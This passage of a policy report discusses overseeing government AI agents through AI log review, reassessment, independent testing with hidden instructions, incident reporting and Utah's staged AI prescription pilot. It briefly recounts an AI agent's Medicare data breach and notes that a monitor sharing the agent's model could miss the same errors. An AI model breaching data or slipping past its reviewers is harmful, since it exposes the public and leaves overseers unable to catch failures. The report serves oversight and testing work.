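| Method | Files that people read | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| People check a random 1% of cases | 1,000 | About 1 |
| AI checks every case and people read the ones it flags | 1,079 | 80 |

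The second row assumes that the AI reviewer detects 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound cases. Both rows assume that people recognize every error they see. Under these assumptions, people read about the same number of files but find 80 times as many errors. This is a good reason to expect rare failures, which are hard to find before launch, to be easier to find afterward.

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach gives this argument some support. The company found the incident while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." People could not have read that many records, so software almost certainly did most of the searching. If the agent had left no logs, a similar breach might never have been discovered. But the company searched weeks after the breach, and logs protect people only if someone checks them soon enough.

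The 80% figure is hypothetical, and no agency appears to have published a test of AI review on its own agents. The result would be much worse if the agent and the reviewer used the same model and missed the same errors. The review record would then show no problem where those errors occurred.

Logs also record an agent's actions without showing whether they were correct. Inspectors found the performance data for the IRS's chatbots unreliable, and Cohn (2026) points out in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. To find such errors, the IRS would have to compare the answers with the tax rules. Discrimination would be harder to find, because a log won't normally contain a person's ethnicity.

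Privacy can also limit what logs record. The Government of Canada advises departments to record the exact values an agent enters into a tool only when oversight, security or the integrity of the program requires it. A log might then show that the agent searched an address database, but not which address it searched for. A department that plans to use AI review should decide before launch which values the reviewer will need.

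### Reassessment and independent testing

No government appears to have published evidence on whether the remedies below catch failures in its own AI agents, so the case for each is an inference.

Departments should reassess an agent whenever its permissions change. Canada already has most of the necessary rules, but ArriveCAN showed that a department can keep changing a system without updating its assessment. Access-control software could enforce the rule more reliably by blocking new permissions until the responsible official has recorded a reassessment.

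The amount of reassessment should depend on the change. If an agent gets access to one more set of public documents, the agency might only have to rerun a standard test. If the agent gains the power to send letters or stop payments, the agency should do a full assessment. If the model changes, the agency should at least rerun the tests. With a new model every month and 3,000 test cases each time, there would be 36,000 results to check a year. At 10 minutes each, that would take caseworkers 6,000 hours, so software would have to check most of them.

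Independent testing would improve the evidence. An outside tester could write letters with known correct responses, hide instructions in some of them, and keep the letters secret so that the vendor could not prepare for them. The tester would need a realistic copy of the agency's systems, because the closed requests in the Canadian case study arose from the agent's interaction with other software, and testing the agent alone would not have exposed them.

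Agencies that use the same product could share the cost of testing it. OMB wants agencies to share what they learn from buying AI through an online repository. Officials at the Defense Department, DHS, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration told GAO that they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require them to collect these lessons. All four agencies have agreed to change their policies. The lessons include which contract terms on testing work well. An agency that signs a contract without a right to test may find it hard to get one later, since the vendor has little reason to agree.

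### Incident reporting

If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach within three days of documenting it, the agency would have known by August 15, almost four weeks before the email arrived. But a reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner, and the time before it noticed was probably the longer part of the delay. Vendors would also need a duty to monitor their agents.

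The incident report has to reach someone who will read it promptly. An agency could name a contact for serious incidents in its contracts, but this would not help when the agent belongs to a company the agency has no contract with, as in Australia. For those cases, a government could run a single emergency contact point for all its agencies.

Agencies should report incidents in their own agents too, including those in which a safeguard stopped the agent in time. If one department reports that its ticketing software closes requests unexpectedly, another that uses the same software could fix the problem before anyone loses service. The Canadian guide recommends that departments document how to escalate problems internally and share lessons when they retire an agent. Sharing those lessons when the incident happens would protect people better.

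### Staged release in Utah

In a staged release, an agency gives a system more freedom as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI comes from a private company, Nolla Health. The state authorized the pilot and monitors it but does not run the AI. The pilot is one of three that Utah added in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

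The acne pilot has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The last column of the table shows how much a perfect record would prove, assuming each patient gets one prescription and physicians notice every error.

| Stage | What the physician does | Highest error rate still plausible if there have been no errors (95% standard) |
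|---|---|---|
| Patients 1–100 | Approves each prescription | 3% after 100 patients |
| Patients 101–500 | Reviews each decision afterward | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After patient 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the samples |

The first stage protects patients best, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, a patient may already be using the treatment when the physician finds the mistake. The stages depend on the number of patients, so the AI can't gain more freedom just because time has passed.

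The thresholds are too low to reveal rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. That may be acceptable here, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. An agency whose agent could suspend rent money would need a much longer first stage, in which a caseworker approved each action before it took effect. If that stage covered 3,000 cases, the agency would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. As with older systems, it would also have to decide in advance how many errors to accept and who would stop the agent if there were more.

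US agencies could also use staged release to avoid the assessment, because OMB exempts small pilots. The exemption is reasonable while a person checks every action in advance, but it should end once the agent acts before a person reviews its work. Clifford said the IRS would extend its agent to other areas once it was "tested and proven to be successful." Before the pilot ends, the IRS could publish the number of test cases and the highest acceptable error rate, so outsiders can judge whether the agent has met the standard.
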